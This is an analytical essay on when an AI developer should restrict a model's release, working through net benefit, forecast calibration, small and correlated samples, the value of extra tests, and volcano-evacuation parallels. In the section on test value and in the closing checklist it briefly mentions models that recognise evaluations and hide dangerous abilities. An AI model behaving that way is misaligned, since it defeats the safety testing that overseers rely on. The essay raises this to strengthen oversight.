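Worst-case rules can also lose little performance under ordinary conditions when they assume less ignorance. Kiyani and colleagues tested a rule that uses a partial form of calibration which standard training tends to produce, applying it to staffing a bicycle-hire scheme and investing in housing. Under ordinary conditions, it scored 2% and 4% lower, respectively, than trusting the forecasts. Under the conditions worst for someone who trusted the forecasts, it scored 5% and 7% higher.

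Much therefore depends on α, and estimates of α from a small record tend to be too large. If ten models each had a 30% chance of being dangerous, the share that proved dangerous would differ from 30% by 11 percentage points on average, so even correct forecasts of 30% would appear to have a sizeable error. Rossellini and colleagues show that the average error can be impossible to estimate reliably when experts use many different probabilities.

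The average error is also a poor guide to how much harm the forecasts do. Rossellini and colleagues prove that acting on the forecasts as they stand loses at most α/(1−t) of net benefit compared with the best possible use of them. In the worked record, this limit is 0.097 at a threshold of 0.05, nearly four times the 0.026 that recalibration would recover. At a threshold of 0.2, the limit is 0.116, but recalibration would recover nothing.

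A developer can both recalibrate its forecasts and adjust the cut-off, but it should recalibrate first and adjust only for the error it expects to remain. Using the original α after recalibration would correct for the same error twice.

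## Judging a trigger from few and related releases

Recalibration uses forty past cases to improve the decision on the forty-first, so the developer has to assume that the past cases are a sample of the cases to come. Calculating net benefit does not require this assumption, but inferring from a net benefit of 0.031 that the trigger will do some good on future models does. Related releases can make the sample effectively smaller. If the ten restricted models had been copies of one system, they would all have been dangerous or all safe, and the developer would have learned about only one restriction.

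### The uncertainty in a net benefit of 0.031

Suppose for now that all forty cases are independent. At a threshold of 0.2, a justified restriction adds 1 to the record, a needless one adds −0.25 and a release adds 0. Net benefit is the average of these forty amounts, so its uncertainty can be calculated like that of any other average:

Variance = (3 × 1² + 7 × 0.25²)/40 − 0.031² = 0.085

Standard error = √(0.085/40) = 0.046

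A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.06 to 0.12. The trigger could therefore be very worthwhile or worse than restricting nothing.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. With the same mix of results, the developer would need about 330 independent forecasts before an interval around 0.031 excluded zero. But if the true net benefit were 0.031, about half of all records of that size would give a lower estimate, with an interval that still included zero. The developer would need about 680 forecasts for an 80% chance of excluding zero.

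The comparison with restrict-all is easier to settle. The trigger's advantage is 0.094, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.20, and if the advantage stayed at that level, about 47 forecasts would be enough to exclude zero. A developer with this record could be fairly sure that restricting every model was excessive long before it knew whether restricting ten of them was worthwhile.

These intervals assume that the average of many results follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated AI evaluations in which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about the unknown rate and update it with the data.

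The same method gives the probability that the trigger is beneficial. If the analyst starts by treating every event rate as equally likely, three dangerous models out of ten restricted ones imply an 84% chance that the true rate in that group is above 0.2, which would mean the trigger beats restrict-none. Three out of thirty unrestricted models imply an 89% chance that the true rate in that group is below 0.2, which would mean the trigger beats restrict-all. With so few cases, the starting assumption matters. Treating every rate as equally likely has the same effect as adding one imaginary dangerous model and one safe one to each group. If the analyst instead adds one dangerous model and four safe ones to the restricted group, the 84% falls to 70%.

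### Checking calibration takes more cases

In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) drew samples of different sizes from a large set of patient data to see how reliably each size could assess six published models. They concluded that a study needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. For a simple check of whether forecasts are too high or too extreme overall, Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 100 events and 100 non-events, and twice as many of each for a full calibration curve. The worked record has 6 events (dangerous models) and 34 non-events. At that 15% event rate, the developer would need about 670 forecasts for the simple check and more than 1,300 for the curve.

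Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on how the forecasts are distributed. They calculated that a study evaluating a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate would need 949 patients, about 408 of whom would deteriorate. They also simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, with perfectly calibrated forecasts. Across these studies, the estimated event rate ranged from about 0 to 30% among patients with forecasts below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% at a forecast of 90%.

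The apparent errors in the worked record could likewise be partly luck. If forecasts of 0.50 were exactly right, three or fewer of ten such models would be dangerous about 17% of the time. If forecasts of 0.02 were exactly right, two or more of twenty would be dangerous about 6% of the time. Both would happen in only about one in a hundred records, so these experts probably are overconfident. But with so few cases, the developer can't tell whether to correct a forecast of 0.50 to 0.20, 0.30 or 0.40.

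Net benefit can require fewer cases because it depends on only one threshold. In the COVID-19 example, Riley and colleagues needed 407 patients to estimate it with reasonable precision at a threshold of 0.3, but only 38 at 0.1.

### Why releases are related

A developer's models share training methods, and many are revised versions of earlier ones, so a single advance can give several of them the same new ability. The same panel may also judge them all with the same tests. If four forecasts are wrong because of one misleading virology test, the record counts one mistake four times. That mistake is a better guide to future forecasts if the developer keeps using the test.

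Capabilities also tend to persist. Once a model can give real help with a weapon, its successors usually can too, and predicting this takes little skill. Suppose the three justified restrictions in the worked record were of one model and two minor updates to it. Without the updates, the record has 38 forecasts, one justified restriction and seven needless ones:

Net benefit = 1/38 − (7/38) × 0.25 = −0.020

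With a net benefit of −0.020, the trigger now looks worse than restricting nothing. The original 0.031 is also correct, but it includes the benefit of continuing to restrict a system that the developer already knew was dangerous. The new figure measures only how well the trigger worked on models whose abilities were still in doubt. A developer that wants to know whether its experts can spot new dangers should therefore score forecasts about known dangers separately.

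Competitors' releases also connect the cases. If a rival starts selling an equally capable model, restricting any of the developer's own models may avert less harm, so several thresholds rise at once. With the same forty outcomes and restrictions, raising the threshold t from 0.2 to 0.25 lowers net benefit from 0.031 to 0.017.

### How many independent cases the record is worth

Researchers who study pupils in classes or patients in clinics have a standard correction for related cases, the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for groups of equal size:

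Design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. For a trigger, ρ measures the correlation between the amounts that these cases add to net benefit. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

Suppose the forty forecasts cover ten families of models, with four per family and a correlation of 0.5 within families. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 3, or 2.5, so the forty forecasts count as sixteen independent ones. The table shows the effect of other correlations.

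| Correlation within families | Forty forecasts count as | 95% interval for net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | −0.06 to 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 25 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 16 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| 1 | 10 | −0.15 to 0.21 |

Most correlations in educational studies are between 0 and 0.2, though the range is wide. Successive versions of one AI system probably have more in common than pupils who share a classroom, but nobody has measured the correlation for release decisions, and ten families are too few to estimate it well. The intervals in the table are probably still too narrow, since Bowyer and colleagues found that small samples make intervals too narrow even when analysts adjust for related cases.

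The same problem affects the tests that developers run on their models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions, many of which share a passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, researchers still mostly report results without error bars, even though two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

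Asking more questions about each family adds little information. With ten families and a correlation of 0.5, four forecasts per family are equivalent to 16 independent forecasts in total, and a hundred per family are equivalent to just under 20. Adding families helps more, but to match 330 independent forecasts, the developer would need more than 200 families with four forecasts each, which would take about forty years at five families a year. Ten developers with ten families each could combine their records to get the equivalent of 160 independent forecasts, but an interval around 0.031 would still run from −0.01 to 0.08. They would also have to agree on what counts as dangerous, which they currently define differently.

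Election forecasters have a similar problem. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculate that a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. Each election also produces results in fifty states, but a polling error in one state often appears in others. Grimmer and colleagues divide the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy into a part that shrinks as the number of states grows and a part that shrinks only with more elections. In their simulations, telling a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities apart from *The Economist* took 21 elections, or 84 years, even with all the state results.

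The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). He agrees that accuracy alone can't separate reasonable forecasters, but he thinks Grimmer and colleagues exaggerate how long it takes to show that a forecaster beats a coin toss, because they consider only who won and not whether the forecaster predicted a landslide or a narrow win.

An AI developer could use margins in the same way. If a model counts as dangerous when it at least doubles novices' success rate, ratios of 1.9 and 1.0 both count as "no". Experts could forecast the ratio itself, and analysts could measure how far off they were. Calculating net benefit would still require a yes or no, but each release would provide more information about the experts' accuracy.

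### When the models change

Waiting for more releases doesn't fully solve the problem, because the older ones become less relevant. Suppose capabilities grow until every event rate in the worked record has doubled, but the experts' forecasts stay the same. The number of dangerous models then rises from three to six both among the ten with forecasts of 0.50 and among the other thirty.

At a threshold of 0.2, the trigger's net benefit rises from 0.031 to 0.125, but the forecasts no longer add anything. Because 20% of the released models are now dangerous, which is exactly the threshold, restricting every model also has a net benefit of 0.125. The developer might mistake the trigger's higher score for an improvement in its experts. If the event rate among released models rises any further, the developer would do better to restrict every model.

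The calibration error has also changed direction, with forecasts of 0.50 going from 20 percentage points too high to 10 points too low. In the old record, correcting these forecasts to 0.30 helped a developer with a threshold of 0.4. If the developer applies the same correction now, it releases ten models, six of them dangerous, and its net benefit is zero instead of the 0.083 it would get from the uncorrected forecasts.

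Forecasts of AI progress may already have changed in this way. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the experts in the 2022 tournament greatly underestimated benchmark scores, while a later group that forecast only 2025 was about right. The two groups contained different people and predicted over different periods, so the improvement doesn't prove that any particular expert's errors changed. But a developer that raised the later group's benchmark forecasts to correct for the tournament's errors would still have made them less accurate.

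Giving more weight to recent cases reduces the influence of outdated models that are unlike the next one, but it also makes the effective sample smaller. If each family gets half the weight of the one after it, ten families provide about as much information as three equally weighted ones, and the sixteen effective cases fall to about five.

Grimmer and colleagues assumed that election conditions never change, and they note that their estimates of the time required are therefore too low. AI developers have even more reason to expect change, since most new models are meant to do things that the old ones could not.

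### Combining two hazards

Combining forecasts about different dangers also gives a larger sample, but it can hide harmful decisions. In Hoessly's example of 50 men and 50 women, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall but lead to harmful decisions in both groups. The table applies the same numbers to 50 forecasts about biology and 50 about cybersecurity, with a threshold of 0.5.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Combined |
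|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous among models with forecasts of 0.8 | 4 of 10 | 36 of 40 | 40 of 50 |
| Dangerous among models with forecasts of 0.2 | 4 of 40 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 50 |
| Net benefit of the trigger | −0.04 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Net benefit of restrict-none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net benefit of restrict-all | −0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |

The combined forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and the trigger easily beats both default policies. But it does worse than restrict-none for biology and worse than restrict-all for cybersecurity. If the developer ignored the forecasts and restricted every model for cybersecurity and none for biology, the combined net benefit would be 0.34 instead of 0.30.

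Separate records reveal the problem only if they contain enough cases. The verdict on biology depends on ten restricted models. If the true share of such models that are dangerous is 40%, 37% of ten-model records will still contain at least five dangerous ones, and in those records the restrictions will look harmless or even beneficial.

Since experts have erred in opposite directions on benchmarks and laboratory work, the developer should at least calculate the event rate for each hazard separately before combining them. If the rates differ widely, the combined rate may not be accurate for either hazard, even if its interval is narrow.

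### What one release can show

With a single release, net benefit can take only three values. It is 1 if the developer restricts a dangerous model, −t/(1−t) if it restricts a safe one, and 0 if it releases the model without restriction. At a threshold t of 0.2, restricting a safe model gives −0.25.

Calibration has the same limitation. Suppose an expert gives a forecast of 0.3, and the developer restricts the model. The outcome can only be 1 or 0, so it will differ from the forecast by +0.7 or −0.3. Hoessly's two terms then become:

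| | The model is dangerous | The model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment term | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Calibration term | 0.875 | −0.375 |
| Net benefit | 1 | −0.25 |

If the expert is perfectly calibrated, the calibration term averages zero over many such cases, since 0.3 × 0.875 equals 0.7 × 0.375. But in any one case it will be far from zero. A developer that treated the −0.375 as a measure of the expert's error would be blaming the expert for not knowing the outcome in advance.

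A single outcome provides some evidence about which of two forecasters to trust. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) lists four estimates of Hillary Clinton's chance of winning, made on the morning of the election: 72% from FiveThirtyEight, 91% from *The New York Times*, 98% from *The Huffington Post* and 99% from the Princeton Election Consortium. FiveThirtyEight had therefore given her a 28% chance of losing, and Princeton 1%. When she lost, anyone who had trusted the two forecasts equally had reason to favour FiveThirtyEight's by 28 to 1. But her loss didn't show that 28% was the right probability, since the same comparison would have favoured a forecast of 50% even more.

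The strength of this evidence depends on whether the model proves dangerous. Suppose one expert says there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous and another says 3%. A dangerous outcome would favour the first expert by ten to one, but a safe outcome would favour the second by only about 1.4 to one (0.97/0.70). An expert who dismisses every danger can therefore keep a good reputation through a long run of safe models and lose it with the first dangerous one. When a restriction hides the outcome, the developer doesn't get even this much evidence.

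### Acting on an uncertain estimate

A developer with a model ready for release can't wait for 330 forecasts. According to decision theory, it should choose the policy with the highest expected net benefit, however wide the interval around the estimate. In the worked record, the trigger has a higher estimated net benefit than both default policies, but neither difference is statistically significant. A developer that insisted on significance would have no grounds for choosing any of the three. In practice it would probably keep its current policy, even if there were weak evidence against it.

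Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, also doubt that conventional tests and intervals are relevant to net benefit. They use uncertainty to decide whether more research is worthwhile, by calculating how much a further study of a given size can be expected to raise net benefit by improving decisions. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, apply a similar approach to a model for patients with COVID-19. They found that a study judged by its value for decisions could be considerably smaller than one meant to measure calibration precisely.

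This argument applies to AI developers too, since they also have to choose a policy before the evidence is complete. If the forty cases are the best guide to future ones, the developer should keep using the trigger at a threshold of 0.2, even though its net benefit could well be negative.

The harder problem is choosing the best estimate. A hospital can often assume that next month's patients will resemble last month's, so the average in its records is a reasonable estimate. A developer can get 0.031 or −0.020 from the same record, depending on whether it counts updates to a model already known to be dangerous. If the event rate has doubled since those releases, both figures are out of date. The advice to act on the best estimate doesn't help the developer choose between them, and the 95% interval around each figure leaves out the uncertainty about whether to count the updates and whether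 the event rate has changed.

When past releases are equivalent to only sixteen independent cases, other evidence should also count for a lot. If laboratory trials suggest that a new kind of model helps novices much more than its predecessors did, an average over those predecessors shouldn't outweigh the trials.

The advice to do more research is also harder for a developer to follow than for a hospital, which can enrol another thousand patients. A developer can't produce another two hundred independent families of models, and the early ones would be obsolete by the time the rest existed. It can instead score its experts on many smaller questions with known answers, share records with other developers, or run more tests on the model it is about to release.

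## Deciding on one release

A developer with one model awaiting a decision has no outcomes to count, but it can calculate what net benefit to expect. Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, after the developer has corrected its experts' forecast for their past errors. If the developer restricts the model, the restriction is justified with probability q and needless with probability 1 − q:

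Expected net benefit = q − (1−q) × t/(1−t) = (q − t)/(1−t)

Releasing the model has a net benefit of zero, so the developer should restrict it if q is greater than t and release it if q is less than t.

### What the past record adds

A critic could say that net benefit is now unnecessary, because anyone who knows q, B and C can decide without it. A justified restriction is worth B − C, and multiplying the net benefit formula by that amount gives qB − C, the expected gain from restricting.

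The critic is right about the arithmetic, but expected utility takes q as given, and the developer has to estimate it. Suppose a panel forecasts 0.5. In the worked record, forecasts averaging 0.50 came true three times in ten, which gives a q of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.2, restricting the model is worth 0.375 if the panel is right and 0.125 if the record is the better guide. With C at $100 million and B at $500 million, those values are $150 million and $50 million, so restriction is worthwhile on either estimate. At a threshold of 0.4 it would be worthwhile only on the panel's estimate, and a developer that trusted the panel would restrict a model it should release.

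The figure of 0.125 is calculated from the old score. The trigger's net benefit was 0.031 per model over forty models. The trigger restricted ten of them, so the average net benefit per restriction was four times as large, or 0.125. Using that figure for the next model assumes that the model resembles the ten the trigger restricted.

### How firm the verdict is

Three dangerous models out of ten leave a lot of doubt about q. If the developer starts by treating every rate as equally likely, its 95% interval for q runs from 0.11 to 0.61. Restricting would be right for every q in that interval if the threshold were below 0.11, and releasing would be right if the threshold were above 0.61. The developer's threshold of 0.2 is inside the interval, so the decision could be mistaken.

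The developer should still restrict the model, because only the average of the possible values of q affects expected net benefit. The width of the interval matters when the developer is deciding whether to gather more evidence.

The choice of past cases can matter more than the interval. The table shows several ways to get q from the same record. Each value of q is also the highest threshold at which the developer should restrict.

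| How the developer sets q | q | Expected net benefit at t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's forecast, uncorrected | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Three of ten, plus one imaginary dangerous model and one safe one | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| Three of ten | 0.30 | 0.125 |
| Three of ten, plus one imaginary dangerous model and four safe ones | 0.27 | 0.083 |
| One of eight, leaving out two updates to a model already known to be dangerous | 0.125 | −0.094 |

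The verdict changes only in the last row. If two of the ten models were updates of that kind, the developer should use a probability of one in eight for a new model and treat a further update as almost certainly dangerous. The calculations below assume that all ten were separate models, so q is 0.3.

The developer also has to avoid counting evidence twice. If the panel said 0.5 because of a striking laboratory result, the forecast already reflects that result, and the developer shouldn't raise q for it again. The developer can still adjust q for evidence that arrives after the forecast.

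### Pricing one more test

Suppose the developer can run another test, which flags 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| | The test flags the model | The test clears the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Safe | 0.14 | 0.56 |

If the test flags the model, the probability that it is dangerous rises to 0.27/0.41, or 0.66. If the test clears it, the probability falls to 0.03/0.59, or 0.05. With a threshold of 0.2, the developer would restrict the model in the first case and release it in the second:

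Expected net benefit with the test = 0.27 − 0.14 × 0.25 = 0.235

This is 0.11 more than restricting the model without a test, so testing is worthwhile if the test and the delay together cost less than 0.11 of the value of a justified restriction, or $44 million. If each week of delay costs $10 million, the developer can afford to wait about four weeks. Even a perfect test would add only 0.175, or $70 million, so no test of this capability is worth a delay of more than seven weeks.

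The test is valuable because it lets the developer release safe models that the developer would otherwise have restricted. The test clears a safe model with probability 0.56, and avoiding a needless restriction is worth 0.25, so the gain is 0.14. But the test also clears a dangerous model with probability 0.03.

At a threshold of 0.05, the same test is worthless because even a model that passed would have a 5.1% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should restrict it whatever the result. Before paying for a test, a developer should check whether any result would change its decision.

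The 90% detection rate is the figure most open to doubt. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If the test caught only half of dangerous models, a cleared model would still have a 21% chance of being dangerous, and the developer should restrict it anyway. The test has no value here unless it catches more than 53% of dangerous models. It also adds less than calculated if it shares a weakness with tests the panel has already seen.

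### Other rules for the same decision

Developers and regulators could use other rules, some of them alongside the comparison of q with t. The table applies five rules to the same model, assuming that the restriction would avert all the harm.

| Rule | What the developer has to know | Verdict when q = 0.3 and t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict unless danger is ruled out | The probability that counts as "ruled out" | Restrict |
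| Limit on expected harm | q, the harm a dangerous model would do, and the limit | Restrict if the limit is below $150 million |
| Worst case over a range of probabilities | The lowest and highest credible q, and the costs of both errors | Restrict |
| Staged release with a right to reverse | How soon danger would show, and how much harm the developer could still prevent | Depends on how reversible the release is |
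| Safety case | Confidence in each claim, and how the claims are related | Restrict unless the argument supports at least 80% confidence that the model lacks the capability |

Several companies followed the first rule when they added precautionary safeguards in 2025. The rule is useful when nobody can defend a number, but it still has an unstated threshold. If "ruled out" means a probability below 1%, then t is 0.01. One clean result from the test above would lower q from 0.3 to 0.05, and a second would lower it to 0.007, provided that the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. If both would miss the danger for the same reason, the second result adds almost nothing. A strict developer may therefore never release a capable model, while a careless one may rule out danger with weak tests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who risk entrenching ineffective measures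 if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait for proof.

A limit on expected harm accounts for severity but not the cost of the restriction. Here the expected harm is 0.3 × $500 million, or $150 million, so with a limit of $200 million the developer would release the model even if a restriction cost only $1 million.

Anterola and colleagues intend their proposed cyber standard as a minimum tripwire for stronger safeguards, and say that it should not decide releases by itself. In their calculation, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview exceeds the $1 billion benchmark across the whole range of cybercrime damage estimates, but whether access for trusted users exceeds it depends on how well the controls are assumed to work. An auditor would need to know how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often monitoring misses misuse, and how easily attackers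 take over accounts. Still, people can check numerical estimates of harm later. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures show no change, someone can investigate why.

Worst-case rules require only a range for q, here 0.11 to 0.61. A developer that wants to minimise its largest loss treats q as 0.61 and restricts at any threshold below that. One that wants to minimise its largest regret, as with the adjusted cut-offs discussed earlier, uses the midpoint, 0.36. Both rules depend on the ends of the range. If one expert persuades the panel that q could be 0.9, the first developer will restrict at any threshold below 0.9, even if the other experts still think 0.3 is most likely.

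Staged release can be better than a full restriction, but only if the developer can undo it. Suppose the developer admits a small group of users for three months, at a cost of $20 million. A dangerous model reveals itself in that time with probability 0.8, and a safe one never looks dangerous. If the developer then restricts the model at the full cost of $100 million, it can still prevent 95% of the $500 million harm, which is $475 million:

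Expected gain = 0.3 × 0.8 × ($475 million − $100 million) − $20 million = $70 million

A full restriction from the start would gain $50 million. Staged release does better only if reversing it would still prevent at least 78% of the harm. If the developer has published the model's weights, reversing the release would prevent almost none. The figure of 0.8 may also be far too high. The first users are usually people the developer trusts, so three months without an incident is weak evidence about what criminals would do, and a biological attack could take longer than three months to prepare.

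A safety case is a structured argument that a release is safe, in which evidence supports each claim and the claims together support the conclusion. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim, and that simple ways of combining the claims often rely on the questionable assumption that they are independent. If a case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, it would need to be 99.5% sure of each claim. If the developer is 95% sure of each claim but doesn't know how the claims are related, its confidence that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Even if every claim is true, a safety case can fail because nobody thought of the danger that matters.

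A developer can use these methods together in one decision. A model of expected harm can provide B, a staged release is one restriction the developer can choose, and a safety case can set out the evidence for q so that others can challenge it. The developer still needs t to decide how much confidence is enough.

### Evacuating before an eruption

Officials near a restless volcano also have to make single decisions on uncertain evidence. Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, developed cost-benefit criteria for these decisions, and Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, applied the approach to Vesuvius. Officials should evacuate if the probability of a dangerous eruption exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of the evacuation and L is the value of the lives it would save if the volcano erupted. This is the same formula as t = C/B.

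Moving people out for three months costs about €8,000 each. Marzocchi and Woo value a life at €800,000 or more, partly because the authorities offered families €30,000 to move away from the volcano for good. That is about €8,600 per person, to avoid a roughly 1% chance of dying in an eruption. They also estimate that about a tenth of the evacuated population would owe their lives to the evacuation:

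t = €8,000 / (0.1 × €800,000) = 0.1

Officials should therefore evacuate at a 10% probability of eruption, even though the volcano will most likely not erupt. Marzocchi and Woo observe that scientists tend to want more certainty because they fear blame for a false alarm, while residents might find even a 5% risk intolerable.

The threshold varies greatly with the place and the assumptions. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (2023) uses the same approach for the volcanic field around Auckland. Its thresholds range from 0.3% to 2%, depending on which of two values it assigns to a human life and which of two evacuation lengths it assumes. *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* (Woo, 2018) examines whether to close the crater of Mount Ontake in Japan on the day in 2014 when an eruption killed at least 58 hikers. Closing it would have cost each hiker a day out worth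 about $100, so closure was justified if the chance of an eruption that day was above 1 in 4,000, or about 2.3% over three months. The Japanese authorities had seen far fewer warning signs than before a harmless eruption in 2007, and they left the alert at its lowest level.

This reasoning was tested in Guadeloupe in 1976, when officials moved about 73,000 people away from the La Soufrière volcano. Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) reconstruct the crisis in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*. On 10 August, five days before the main evacuation order, one visiting expert estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, which together imply a 12.5% chance of a large eruption. Within three days, scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, apparently a sign of rising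 magma. The day after the order, the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

The glass turned out to come from deposits left by an eruption in about 1530. The volcano produced steam explosions but no magma, and nobody died. The evacuation lasted six months and cost about $342 million.

Woo warns against judging decisions such as the evacuation by their outcomes. In his 2018 paper, he suggests assigning a loss to each of the four combinations of evacuation and eruption, and scoring past decisions with the probabilities that people could have had at the time. Hincks and colleagues provide such probabilities, based on seven volcanologists' estimates in 2007 of how strongly each kind of evidence available in 1976 pointed to an eruption. Combining the estimates gave a probability, as of 31 August 1976, of about 0.4 for a magmatic eruption or blast and 0.5 for no eruption.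 Hincks and colleagues conclude that a formal case could have supported the evacuation.

With the Vesuvius figures, the threshold is 0.1 for a three-month evacuation and 0.2 for a six-month one. The expert's estimate of 0.125 lies between the two, and 0.4 is above both. So the case for the evacuation depends on which estimate officials should have trusted and how long they expected people to be away. Hindsight weakens the later estimate, because the seven volcanologists knew how the crisis had ended and acknowledged that they couldn't fully return to the thinking of 1976. A developer avoids this problem by writing down its q before a release.

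Marzocchi and Woo also give a rule for whether to wait for the next scientific bulletin once the probability is above the threshold, which is much like deciding whether to run another test. Waiting may avoid a needless evacuation if the threat recedes, but it may leave too little time to get everyone out if the threat grows. If the threat is equally likely to recede or grow and C/L is 0.1, officials should evacuate at once if waiting would leave more than an extra 10% of people behind. A developer can use the same rule for a model already in use. With a threshold of 0.2 and even odds that the next test will be reassuring, it should restrict the model immediately if waiting would make more than 20% of the harm impossible to prevent. If the model is still in the laboratory, waiting doesn't reduce how much harm can be prevented, so the developer only has to weigh the drawbacks of delay.

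Montserrat has the best record of forecasts. Scientists there have given officials numerical probabilities since 1997, using Cooke's method of weighting experts. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, compared 110 of these forecasts with what happened. Of the 75 that concerned threats to life, 83% beat an uninformed baseline. This is encouraging, but the test is not demanding, because a forecast beats the baseline whenever it is even slightly closer to the outcome. Most decisions about which areas to close were consistent with the assessed risk, but Aspinall and Wadge could trace few if any directly to the scientists' advice. Officials had not used cost-benefit thresholds. Volcanology therefore shows that experts can give useful probabilities during a crisis, but it provides much less evidence that officials will act on a calculated threshold.

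The parallel with volcano forecasting is weakest on outcomes and on who decides. An evacuation doesn't stop an eruption, so volcanologists learn whether their forecast was right whatever officials do. AI developers can learn this only if they forecast capabilities and keep testing the models they restrict. Scientists advise on a volcano and public officials decide, whereas an AI developer often does both. In Grindavík, an Icelandic town that has faced eruptions and earthquakes since 2023, the people at risk helped to set the limits. GFDRR, a disaster-risk programme at the World Bank, describes workshops in which officials, emergency workers, businesses and community representatives agreed on separate risk thresholds for different activities, and on safety conditions they would not compromise on.

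### What a reviewer should ask to see

- The event, the exact restriction, the checker and the date for checking, all written down before the forecast.
- Each expert's probability before the group discussed it, and the evidence the expert had seen.
- The past forecasts behind q, their outcomes, and the value of q if the developer leaves out updates to known models.
- The values of B and C behind t, who chose them, and the range of thresholds over which the decision holds.
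- The error rates of the main tests, with evidence on whether the model could recognise a test and hide its abilities.
- The cost of one more test, and the result that would have changed the decision.
- The conditions for tightening or lifting the restriction, and proof that the developer can still reverse the release.
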